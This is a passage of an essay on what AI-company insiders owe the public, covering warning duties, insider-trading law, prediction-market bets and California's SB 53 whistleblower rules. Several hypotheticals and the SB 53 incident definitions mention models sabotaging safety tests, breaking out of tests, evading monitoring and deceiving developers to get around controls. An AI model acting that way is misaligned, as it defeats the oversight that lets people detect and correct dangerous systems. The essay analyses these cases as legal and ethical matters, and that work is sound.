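People who don't know about a danger can't decide how to respond to it. If they knew, some would do what Henry did, if they could afford it. Many more might change careers, postpone a move or spend more time with their children. They could also join together to press politicians to reduce the danger, which no shelter-owner can do alone. Private preparation protects one household at best, whereas a warning gives people a chance to prevent the catastrophe. An insider who keeps her fear to herself leaves others unable to prepare or to push for prevention, though her silence matters less when many colleagues are speaking.

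Her job makes the silence harder to defend. A homeowner who notices the river rising and drives to her sister's house without telling anyone has been a poor neighbour. An engineer who quietly moves her family uphill while she continues to work on a dam she thinks may burst has done something worse, because her work helps put the people in the valley in danger and they might reasonably expect her to warn them.

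Anthropic would reject the comparison. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company is trying to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. If that works, its staff are more like engineers reinforcing a dam that somebody else would have built badly. More than 100 protesters evidently don't believe this. They gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares were listed and demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors by themselves. But even if the company were right, the engineer's silence would need explaining, because somebody reinforcing a dam still has no obvious reason to hide from the people below that it might fail.

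The insider still doesn't have to disclose her private preparations. A shelter is weak evidence of what its owner believes, so the public loses very little by not knowing about it. People would learn far more from her estimate of the risk and her reasons for it, and she can usually give both without mentioning her preparations. Actively reassuring people is much worse than staying silent. An executive who tells customers that the risks are under control while preparing a refuge for fear that they aren't is deceiving them, and the right to privacy doesn't justify that.

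### The Helsinki warning

The US government has faced a similar complaint about its own staff. On 5 December 1988, a man telephoned the American embassy in Helsinki and said that within two weeks someone would bomb a Pan Am aircraft flying from Frankfurt to the United States. He said a Finnish woman would unknowingly carry the bomb on board. The Federal Aviation Administration passed the warning to American airlines, and the State Department sent it to embassies in Europe.

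On 13 December the embassy in Moscow posted a notice about the call, telling staff they could decide for themselves whether to change their travel plans. Other Americans in the city, including journalists and business people, saw it too. Neither Pan Am nor the government told the airline's passengers.

On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The flight had begun in Frankfurt and was on its way from London to New York. When the bereaved families learned about the Moscow notice, many concluded that the government had given its own people a chance to avoid the flight and left everyone else to board it.

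The Helsinki call was almost certainly a hoax. Finnish police identified a man they believed had made it and found no link to a real plot, and investigators later traced the bomb to Libyan intelligence officers. The call apparently came so close to the attack by coincidence. Several US officials were among the dead, so the warning had hardly enabled government staff to escape in secret. But the families' complaint did not depend on the call being genuine. Officials had taken the call seriously enough to warn one group of travellers, but another group facing the same apparent danger had heard nothing.

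A presidential commission said in 1990 that, in general, any public warning of a threat to aviation should go to everyone, to avoid even the appearance of favouritism. Congress wrote this rule into law later that year in the Aviation Security Improvement Act. Officials may now warn selected travellers of a threat to civil aviation only if it applies to them alone. The State Department adopted a broader version, known as the "no double standard" policy, for Americans abroad.

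Under that policy, an embassy that shares important security information with the official American community should make the same or similar information available to private US citizens if the threat applies to them too. A committee of senior embassy staff assesses the threat and decides what to tell employees. If it tells them to avoid a market, for example, the embassy also sends an alert to private citizens who have registered with it and publishes the alert online. Embassies normally clear the wording with Washington first, but they can act at once when the danger is immediate.

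The policy also covers what the government does to protect its own people. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the State Department ordered the families of its embassy staff to leave Kyiv. On the same day, it publicly advised other Americans there to consider leaving. Moving the families out without telling other Americans would have been a double standard, even if nobody had sent the families a written warning.

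The policy does not require a general alert about a plot aimed only at diplomats. The department has traditionally reserved the obligation for threats that are specific, credible and impossible to counter by other means, because frequent vague alerts would teach travellers to ignore them. Private citizens receive the warning but not necessarily the intelligence behind it. The policy protects Americans, so a Ukrainian in Kyiv could read the published advice but had no claim under the policy. An embassy can also comply by telling nobody, since that treats everyone equally. An ambassador who fears the diplomatic trouble of a public alert might therefore hesitate to warn the staff.

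### Does the principle fit a belief?

The State Department's policy applies to a government, which has responsibilities to its citizens that no AI researcher has. As a moral principle, though, it could apply to anyone: people who think a danger is serious enough to protect themselves from should not keep quiet about it to others who face it.

The case for warning others is clearest when a company protects its own staff. If an AI developer told employees to leave a city because a model had obtained the means to make a pathogen, the threat would be specific, the neighbours would be just as exposed, and the case for telling them would be overwhelming. Sutskever's bunker would have raised a similar problem if OpenAI had built it. A company that shelters its scientists from its own product has judged the danger real enough to spend money on, and people outside could fairly ask what it knew.

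The comparison with aviation threats fits a private belief less well. A belief such as "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade" isn't about a specific event or date. Passengers can take another flight, but people can't go elsewhere to escape a global danger. Under the 1990 act, officials had to consider, before issuing a public notice, whether passengers could do anything to reduce their risk. By that standard, a forecast of extinction is of very little use to an individual. Voters and legislators can do more about the danger, so it makes sense to direct the warning at them.

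Whether someone who prepares for a disaster has a duty to tell others seems to depend on whether they know something others don't. Preparing isn't enough to create that duty, because even a small risk can make it sensible. Nobody expects a person who buys fire insurance to alert the street, because the neighbours know as much about house fires as the buyer does. The Moscow notice was different because embassy staff had information that the passengers lacked.

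That separates cases that look alike from outside. Kokotajlo stopped saving two years before he joined OpenAI, so he had no inside knowledge to share then, and he has since published his views at length. Suppose instead that an engineer with no particular fear of AI watches a model sabotage a safety test and orders a shelter the next day. She changed her mind because of something at work that her neighbours had no chance to see. Under the principle, they have a strong claim to hear that she is newly alarmed. They aren't entitled to the test results, just as the State Department can tell travellers to avoid a market without revealing who informed on the bombers. Even telling them she is alarmed may reveal something confidential, so she may do better to take the matter to the board or an official first.

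Lockerbie also undermines the excuse that the belief may be wrong. The Helsinki warning was wrong, but the selective notice was still unfair because officials who doubted the call had let some people act on it. An insider who thinks the danger is too uncertain to mention should ask why she prepared for it. She can find a respectable answer in the shelter calculation, since a 1% risk can justify a tent without justifying a panic. She could also tell a worried friend, "I think it's unlikely, but I've taken some precautions," which would be accurate and wouldn't start a panic.

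She has the same way out that the policy leaves to embassies. She could avoid a double standard by cancelling the shelter and staying silent, but that would help nobody. Fairness between herself and others therefore can't be all she owes them. If she would have a duty to warn even without having made any preparations, that duty must rest on something else, such as her part in creating the danger.

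Selling shares is a common precaution, but it can't be defended as harmless, because the buyer may not know what frightened the insider. This is partly why Senator Richard Burr's share sales in early 2020, shortly before the market fell in the pandemic, caused an outrage that stockpiling food would not have.

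## May an insider trade on an alarming belief?

An insider who sells her shares because she is frightened of AI generally breaks no US law if her fear comes from public evidence and she knows nothing important about the company that investors don't. Many AI staff would fail the second condition because they learn such information in their ordinary work. No federal statute explicitly bans insider trading, as Axelrod and Engelmyer explain in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*. Judges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US share trading, have built the law case by case from a general ban on fraud.

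### Disclose or abstain

In November 1959 the directors of Curtiss-Wright, an aircraft manufacturer, voted to cut its dividend. One of them also worked for a stockbroking firm, Cady, Roberts & Co., and he phoned the firm with the news before it was public. A partner there, Robert Gintel, promptly sold several thousand Curtiss-Wright shares for customers. In 1961 the SEC ruled that this was fraud. It said that someone in Gintel's position had to tell the buyer what he knew or, if he couldn't properly do that, give up the sale. It reasoned that the company had shared the information for business purposes rather than anyone's personal benefit, and that it was unfair to take advantage of people who had no way of getting it.

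A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a company's own staff in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968). The mining company had drilled a test hole in Ontario in November 1963 and found very rich copper and zinc ore. It kept the result secret so it could buy the surrounding land cheaply. Several people who knew about the hole, including geologists, bought shares, and the price had roughly doubled by the time the company announced its discovery the following April. The court held that anyone with material inside information must either disclose it to the investing public or not trade in the company's shares. It accepted that the company had a good business reason for secrecy, so the staff weren't free to disclose the discovery and their only lawful choice was not to buy.

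This is the disclose-or-abstain rule. It restricts trading but doesn't create a duty to warn, so an employee who learns that a model is dangerous can comply by not trading, even if she tells nobody. The Supreme Court later stated the general principle: "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5," the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. Companies have disclosure duties of their own, but those don't oblige a researcher to speak to the public.

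US law also does not entitle every trader to equal information. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer in New York that handled documents for takeover bids. The documents concealed the names of the target companies, but he worked them out, bought the companies' shares and made about $30,000. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he had no relationship of trust with the people who sold to him. *When the Theory Does Not Fit*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, sums up the principle as "no duty, no liability". The European Union goes further and forbids anyone who knowingly holds inside information from trading, however they got the information.

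The Supreme Court closed part of the gap in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning to bid for Pillsbury, the food company. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their information for himself, which lawyers call misappropriation. The Court added that the fraud rule doesn't apply if the trader tells whoever entrusted him with the information that he plans to trade on it, because he hasn't deceived them, although he may still have broken other laws. So in a misappropriation case, even "disclose" means telling one's employer or client, not the public.

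Under these cases, an AI researcher who uses a secret to trade her own company's shares wrongs its shareholders. If she uses it to trade something else, she may have wronged her employer.

### How unlikely can a material event be?

The rule covers only material nonpublic information. A dividend cut is clearly material, but it is harder to say when an unlikely disaster is. The Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, had repeatedly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them, and shareholders who had sold too early sued. The Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

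Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and there is a 1% chance of an event that would wipe it out. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $10 billion.

That is an enormous sum, but it is only 1% of the share price, and a technology company's shares can move that much in a morning. The Court asked whether a fact would significantly change the total mix of information available to a reasonable investor, and it set no numerical threshold.

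That mix includes whatever investors already believe. If the market already allows for a 1% risk, another person's estimate of 1% adds nothing. But if an unpublished test would lead an informed investor to raise the estimate from 1% to 5%, that investor would value the whole company about $40 billion lower. An ordinary setback can matter even more. If a failed safety test creates a 50% chance of a delay that would cost the company a tenth of its value, the expected loss is $50 billion.

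Employees' own trades can help prove that information was material. The judges in *Texas Gulf Sulphur* noted that some of the buyers had never owned the company's shares before, and took the timing of their purchases as strong evidence that the drilling result was important. If a researcher sold all their company shares the morning after an alarming test, prosecutors could make the same argument.

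The event in these calculations has to be one that investors survive, such as an accident that leads the government to shut the company down, because nobody can collect a bet on human extinction. Extinction would make both shares and cash worthless, so the possibility has little effect on the choice between them. An employee who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and expects the company to prosper otherwise has no reason to prefer cash, unless she wants to spend the money while she can. The trades that could make her money are on nearer and smaller events, such as a security breach, a delayed model or a new law, which insiders sometimes learn of before anyone else.

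### Beliefs, test results and mixed motives

A gloomy opinion formed from published research is not inside information. People may trade on their own analysis, even when it is much better than the buyer's. An opinion that an insider has published isn't secret either, but news takes a little time to count as public. One Texas Gulf director ordered shares just after the company announced its discovery to reporters, and the court held that he should have waited until the news could be expected to appear on the main financial newswire.

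An unpublished test result, such as a model's sabotage of its own safety test, is different because investors can't see it and it might delay a product. An opinion can also be a fact about the company, depending on who holds it. If the head of safety privately concludes that the next model is too dangerous to release, and her view usually decides the matter, a colleague who hears of it has learned something about the company's plans.

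A trader accused of using inside information may appeal to the "mosaic theory". Under this theory, a trader may combine many pieces of public and nonpublic information into her own judgement, provided that no single piece is material. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that this defence failed for several prominent defendants, including Raj Rajaratnam and Rajat Gupta. It seems especially risky for a safety researcher, whose information may include results that would move the share price by themselves.

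An innocent reason to sell may not protect an insider. Under Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000, a sale counts as based on inside information if the seller was aware of that information at the time. Suppose a researcher decides to sell after reading a published paper in January, then learns in March that the company will delay its next model. If she sells in April, before the delay is public, she breaks the SEC's rule even if she would have sold anyway.

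Some courts are more lenient. Axelrod and Engelmyer describe a split that began in the 1990s. The appeals court for New York required only that the defendant knowingly possessed the secret. The appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama required that he had used it, but presumed he had unless he showed otherwise. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required prosecutors to prove use in a criminal case. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. A San Francisco researcher with a well-documented earlier decision to sell might therefore escape conviction, but she would be foolish to count on it.

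### Exposing a fraud while others sell

In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding, told an investment analyst named Raymond Dirks that the company was a fraud. Equity Funding, which sold life insurance and mutual funds, had invented tens of thousands of insurance policies. Secrist said regulators had done nothing when other employees brought them similar allegations. He asked Dirks to check the story and expose the fraud.

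Dirks flew to Los Angeles and interviewed people at the company. Senior managers denied the fraud, but some employees confirmed it. He urged the *Wall Street Journal*'s Los Angeles bureau chief to publish the story. The bureau chief declined, partly because he feared a libel suit and partly because he couldn't believe so large a fraud had gone undetected. Dirks also talked openly to clients and other investors. Neither he nor his firm owned any Equity Funding shares, but five investment advisers who heard from him sold holdings worth more than $16 million.

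The share price fell from $26 to below $15 in about two weeks, and the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in it. California's insurance regulators then seized the company's records and found the evidence. Both the SEC's lawsuit against Equity Funding and the *Journal*'s story, which relied heavily on what Dirks had gathered, came only after that, and the company collapsed.

The SEC then brought proceedings against Dirks for passing inside information to people who sold, but only censured him because he had helped uncover the fraud. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court cleared him six to three. The majority held that a person who receives a tip inherits a duty not to use it only if the insider broke a duty by giving it, which depends on whether the insider benefited personally. Secrist and his colleagues wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing, so they had broken no duty and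 Dirks had inherited none.

The three dissenters were concerned about the people who bought the advisers' $16 million of shares. Those buyers paid for a company that was about to collapse, and Secrist's good motives did not help them. Although a ruling against Dirks would have discouraged others from investigating, the dissenters' moral point is strong, because some investors who happened to know Dirks escaped losses that fell on strangers instead.

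Under the decision, an AI insider doesn't become liable for insider trading merely because people who hear her warning sell their shares, though she may still have broken a confidentiality agreement. The ruling doesn't protect her if she sells her own shares before she exposes the company, because she would then be trading on the secret herself. It might not protect her if she tips her family, either. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an insider who gives inside information to a relative who trades on it receives a personal benefit, much as if she had traded and handed over the profits. An engineer can tell her brother that she is frightened about AI and is moving house. If she also tells him about last week's failed test and he bets against the company's shares, both of them could be liable.

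### Senator Burr's sales

Richard Burr, a Republican from North Carolina, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee when Covid-19 began to spread. On 7 February 2020 he and a fellow senator published an article assuring readers that the United States was better prepared than ever for such threats. On 13 February he sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million in 33 transactions. The market peaked six days later and lost about a third of its value by late March.

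On 27 February, two weeks after the sales, Burr spoke at a private lunch for businesses and other organisations connected with his state. He told them the virus spread more aggressively than anything in recent history and compared it to the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. The public heard this only on 19 March, when National Public Radio broadcast a recording. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed the share sales the same day.

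Burr said that he had relied only on public news, particularly CNBC's reporting from Asia. This was possible, since anyone could read about the lockdown in Wuhan by then. But he also received government briefings. The STOCK Act, a 2012 law that Burr and only two other senators voted against, makes clear that members of Congress have a duty not to trade on nonpublic information they learn through their work.

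The FBI seized Burr's phone in May 2020, and he stepped aside as committee chairman. The Justice Department closed its investigation in January 2021 without charging him. The SEC kept investigating. It told a court that Burr had phoned his brother-in-law on the day of the sales, and that the brother-in-law had called a broker a minute after they hung up. The SEC ended its investigation of Burr in January 2023, also without taking action.

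Neither the outcome nor Burr's later remarks at the lunch can establish what he knew on 13 February. But the case shows how hard it is to tell whether a belief came from newspapers or from briefings when the same person had both. An investigator would face the same problem with an AI researcher who reads both published papers and confidential test results. Much of the anger at Burr had little to do with the legal question, because voters could see that he had told them the country was well prepared and then protected his own money.

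### Shares in other companies

A frightened employee might bet against a supplier or a rival rather than trade her own company's shares. Lawyers call this "shadow trading", and the leading case on it is *SEC v. Panuwat*. In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. Minutes later, he bought options in Incyte, another mid-sized drug company. According to Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, he expected the deal to raise similar companies' share prices, and his investment doubled in value.

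A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024, and the judge ordered him to pay a penalty of about $321,000. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* quotes the trial court's reasoning that both companies belonged to "a niche section of the biopharmaceutical market", so news about one was material to the other. Panuwat had breached his duty to Medivation by using its secret.

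The Ninth Circuit heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. According to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), one judge called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy", while another had doubts about the defence. The law firm thought Panuwat would at best win a new trial. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, so no appeals court has yet endorsed the theory that the jury accepted.

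Much of the argument concerned Medivation's own trading policy, which barred staff from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat said that the list was complete and that Incyte fell into none of its categories. That argument often wouldn't help an AI researcher whose employer had the same policy, because even Panuwat's narrow reading would cover the employer's major chip suppliers and rival laboratories. She would run less legal risk by moving her retirement savings out of a broad share fund, because one company's secret rarely matters much to a fund that holds hundreds of companies, though it might if the secret were alarming enough to move the whole market.

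### Bets on AI companies

Prediction markets let people bet on events directly. A typical contract pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known platforms, offer contracts on elections, wars and the release dates of AI models. An employee who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can buy a contract on that release for 20 cents and collect $1 on Friday.

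In December 2025 several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, The Information reported. Nobody has publicly shown that the account holders worked at OpenAI. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting *Wired*, reports that the company did fire an employee over betting. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff in 2026 that the person had used confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

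A case against a Google engineer has gone much further. On 27 May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he looked up confidential data on Google's most-searched people of 2025 and then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket, making a profit of about $1.2 million. The internal tool he used was marked "Google Confidential" in red, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* adds that he allegedly bet first on the rapper Kendrick Lamar and switched to the singer d4vd when the internal data changed. The charges carry maximum sentences of 10 to 20 years each.

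Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the case, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports his lawyers' arguments that his bets were gambling and not financial contracts, that the United States has no authority over an Italian in Zurich who used a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

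The last argument draws on the case of Nathaniel Chastain, a manager at the digital collectibles marketplace OpenSea, who bought items he knew the site was about to feature. An appeals court threw out his conviction in July 2025, holding that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has economic value of its own to the business. Some safety test results might fail that requirement, since a company may gain nothing commercially from knowing that its model cheats. But Sidley points out that commodities fraud doesn't require the information to be property, so this limit on wire fraud may not help an AI researcher much.

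The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, brought a parallel civil case against Spagnuolo. It maintains that event contracts are "swaps", a kind of derivative, so its ban on fraud covers them. In February 2026 it warned traders that they can break the law by using confidential information in breach of a duty. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) gives an employee's duty to her employer as an example. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* quotes David Miller, the agency's enforcement director, calling it a "myth" that insider trading rules don't apply to these markets. In October the agency proposed rules to write its authority over event contracts into its regulations, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

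That position is in slight tension with the CFTC's older view that people in derivatives markets may trade on secrets they obtained lawfully. A grain company, for example, can hedge using what it knows about its own harvest. The two views are consistent if the offence is betraying whoever supplied the information, which is the theory of *O'Hagan*. The greater legal uncertainty is whether these contracts are swaps at all. States that regard them as gambling are fighting the platforms in court, and Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, told *Wired* that the question will probably reach the Supreme Court.

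Prediction markets affect AI staff mainly by making it possible to trade on many more secrets. As Akin Gump observes in *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026), Google's search rankings would hardly move its parent company's share price, but they decided the outcome of these bets. Shareholders might not care about a two-week delay to a minor model either, but it could settle a contract on the release date.

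An insider could also trade on her own plans. ArentFox Schiff discusses George Santos, a former congressman who reportedly bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address after announcing that he would. The firm doubts that trading on one's own intentions is misappropriation, because the information doesn't belong to anyone else. Kalshi's rules still forbid it because they bar anyone who can influence the outcome. A researcher who bet on her own public resignation would break the same rules. If she sold her employer's shares the day before issuing a warning that she expected to lower their price, her legal position would be even weaker, because she owes a duty to the shareholders.

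Some people defend insiders' bets because they put information into the price. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that the platforms have courted insiders, arguing that their bets provide a "signal". In principle, a sudden jump in the price of a contract on a serious AI accident could alert the public without anyone leaking a document. But it would be a poor warning, because nobody could tell from the price whether the buyer was a frightened engineer or a gambler, or what was wrong. The engineer would also make more money the longer she kept other people from finding out while she was buying, and she would lose her stake if somebody prevented the accident.

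### Selling on a schedule

Staff with most of their wealth in one company's shares have good reasons to sell some of them, whatever they think about AI. Rule 10b5-1 gives them a way to do so even if they later learn material nonpublic information. An employee adopts a written plan while she has no such information. The plan fixes the number of shares, the prices and the dates, or a formula for them, and a broker carries it out without further instructions from her.

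For example, a researcher could arrange in March to sell 500 shares on the first day of each month from May. If a model breaks out of a test in June, the July sale can still go ahead because she arranged it before she knew. Under changes the SEC adopted in 2022, most employees must wait at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. Directors and senior officers must wait 90 to 120 days. Changing the amounts, prices or dates counts as adopting a new plan, so the employee must again have no material inside information, and the waiting period restarts. She may cancel a plan, since cancelling is not a trade, but cancelling when the news is good and continuing when it is bad would suggest that she never adopted it in good faith.

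Staff of a newly listed company, such as Anthropic, face further limits. The banks that arrange a listing usually ask employees to agree not to sell their shares, often for about 180 days. After that, companies commonly allow sales only in windows after quarterly results. If company policy permits, an employee may be able to adopt a plan before the ban ends and start selling under it afterwards.

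The hardest part for a safety researcher may be finding a day when she has no material inside information. Most of an accountant's inside information becomes public when the company reports its results, but someone who tests unreleased models may learn something new before her last findings are public. Her best opportunity is probably soon after a major release, when the company has published its test results and she doesn't yet know much about the next model. She should ask the company's lawyers before adopting a trading plan, and many companies require their approval.

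A scheduled trading plan suits an insider whose fear comes from public evidence and has been building for years, but it does not let her act on a test result from last night. It also helps anyone who may later speak out, because an employee who has sold most of her shares this way has less to gain from praising the company or frightening its investors.

### How far the analogy goes

The moral idea behind disclose-or-abstain, that people should not profit from those they keep in ignorance, extends beyond the stock market. Suppose an engineer learns from an unpublished report that her company's new data centre is likely to contaminate the local water, and she sells her nearby house to a family who know nothing about it. Securities law doesn't cover house sales, but she has treated the family much as Gintel treated the buyers of Curtiss-Wright shares.

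US law doesn't take the idea that far. Texas Gulf's staff broke the law by buying shares from people who didn't know about the ore, yet the court accepted the company's wish to buy land from owners who didn't know either as a legitimate reason for secrecy. The staff owed the shareholders a duty that the company didn't owe the landowners. The dispute about AI companies is over whether their researchers owe the public anything, and a rule that assumes a duty can't settle that.

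The rule against insider trading forbids selling shares on secret information. Such a sale passes the seller's loss to a stranger, which is wrong even if she acts from fear rather than greed. The rule is little help in judging private preparations such as storing food, because they don't pass a loss to a buyer.

The disclose-or-abstain rule is also too easy to satisfy to guide decisions about warning people. A researcher who believes that her company's next model could kill thousands can keep every share, place no bets, say nothing and still comply fully. The rule protects people from a bad bargain with someone who knows more than they do, but most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm will never trade with her.

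## What can an insider legally say, and to whom?

An insider in the United States may generally tell anyone that AI could kill everyone, provided she reveals no company secrets and hasn't promised not to criticise her employer. Her employer may still be free to fire her for it. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and employers can fire most American workers for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some firings, but they protect only certain workers, and only when they report certain kinds of information to certain recipients.

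California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, gives workers some unusual protection for their opinions. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code bar employers from controlling their workers' political activity, and the state's Supreme Court held in 1979 that this includes openly supporting a cause. A researcher who campaigned for a law to slow AI development might have a claim if her company fired her for it, though nobody seems to have tested such a claim by an employee who wanted to restrain her own employer's product.

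### Who can use SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is out of date and omits Anthropic, which had already published a compliance framework for the law and now takes in $500 million about every three days.

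The law's strongest protections go to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes injury, death or loss of property.
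- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour is almost certainly a covered employee, but an engineer who trains them may not be. LawAI points out that a broad reading of the definition would cover anyone working on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team. The definition excludes contractors, although a court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee.

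### What she can report

A covered employee can report that her company has broken SB 53. Even if the company has broken no law, she can report that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, as long as the danger comes from a catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user.

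If an evaluator finds that a model reliably gives expert help with making a pathogen, and the company plans to release it next week without fixing the problem, she has a strong case for protection. If she finds that criminals could direct the same model to shut down a hospital network, she may have none, because a human would be supervising the attack. The definition also depends on the size of the disaster rather than the expected harm, so 40 near-certain deaths fall outside it, while a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths could fall inside if a court considered 1% material.

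Extinction caused by an uncontrolled AI is clearly large enough to qualify. But an employee who says there is a 10% chance of it within a decade hasn't identified a specific danger from her employer's activities. She would need to connect the forecast to something the company is doing, such as giving a model more freedom after it has repeatedly evaded monitoring.

The law doesn't require her to be right, only to have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a danger or a violation. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers. But Sophie Luskin, a Princeton researcher, argued in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that "foreseeable", "material" and the 50-person threshold would give company lawyers much to dispute. Both can be right, because an employee who needs only reasonable cause may still find it hard to show that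 she had reasonable cause to expect 51 casualties.

Employees not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower protections can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, and SB 53 gave AI companies new legal duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An ordinary engineer is therefore protected if she reports that her company hid an incident, but neither law protects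 her if she reports a grave danger that breaks no law.

### Who may receive a report

Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, lists the people a covered employee can take a concern to: the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and the public aren't on the list. Nothing in the section protects an employee who warns the public directly, although Luskin describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public". Luskin also notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

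Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in the report. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, which is an easier test to meet than reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone who reports honestly but on thin evidence has used the channel properly, yet has no claim under section 1107.1 if her name gets out and the company punishes her.

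If the company retaliates, she can sue. Once she shows that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether declining to issue that order would frighten other staff into silence. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

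The financial remedies are less certain. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not mentioning back pay or compensation, while LawAI expects the damages available under existing California law to apply. The state can also fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every five seconds of the third quarter.

A recent dismissal shows why the burden of proof matters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, the company would have to produce strong evidence for its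 explanation, but only if her complaint qualified. Child safety isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so she would probably need to have reported a violation of some other law.

### Why the protections are narrow

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and every employee. The San Francisco Public Press found that dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended in June that the state protect contractors and third parties as well as staff.

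Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the Public Press that AI companies feared for their trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, more might use it unfairly. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out disclosures to the press, since every competitor can read a published secret, but a much weaker one for leaving out contractors, because a contractor's letter to the Attorney General reveals no more than the same letter from an employee.

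Some criticism of the law goes too far, such as the Public Press's comparison with other industries, which lists warnings made before any harm occurs as "not protected". The Public Press appears to have confused the incidents that determine who is covered, most of which involve harm that has already happened, with the dangers that covered employees may report. The law explicitly lets these employees report a danger to public safety, and that can include harm that hasn't happened yet.

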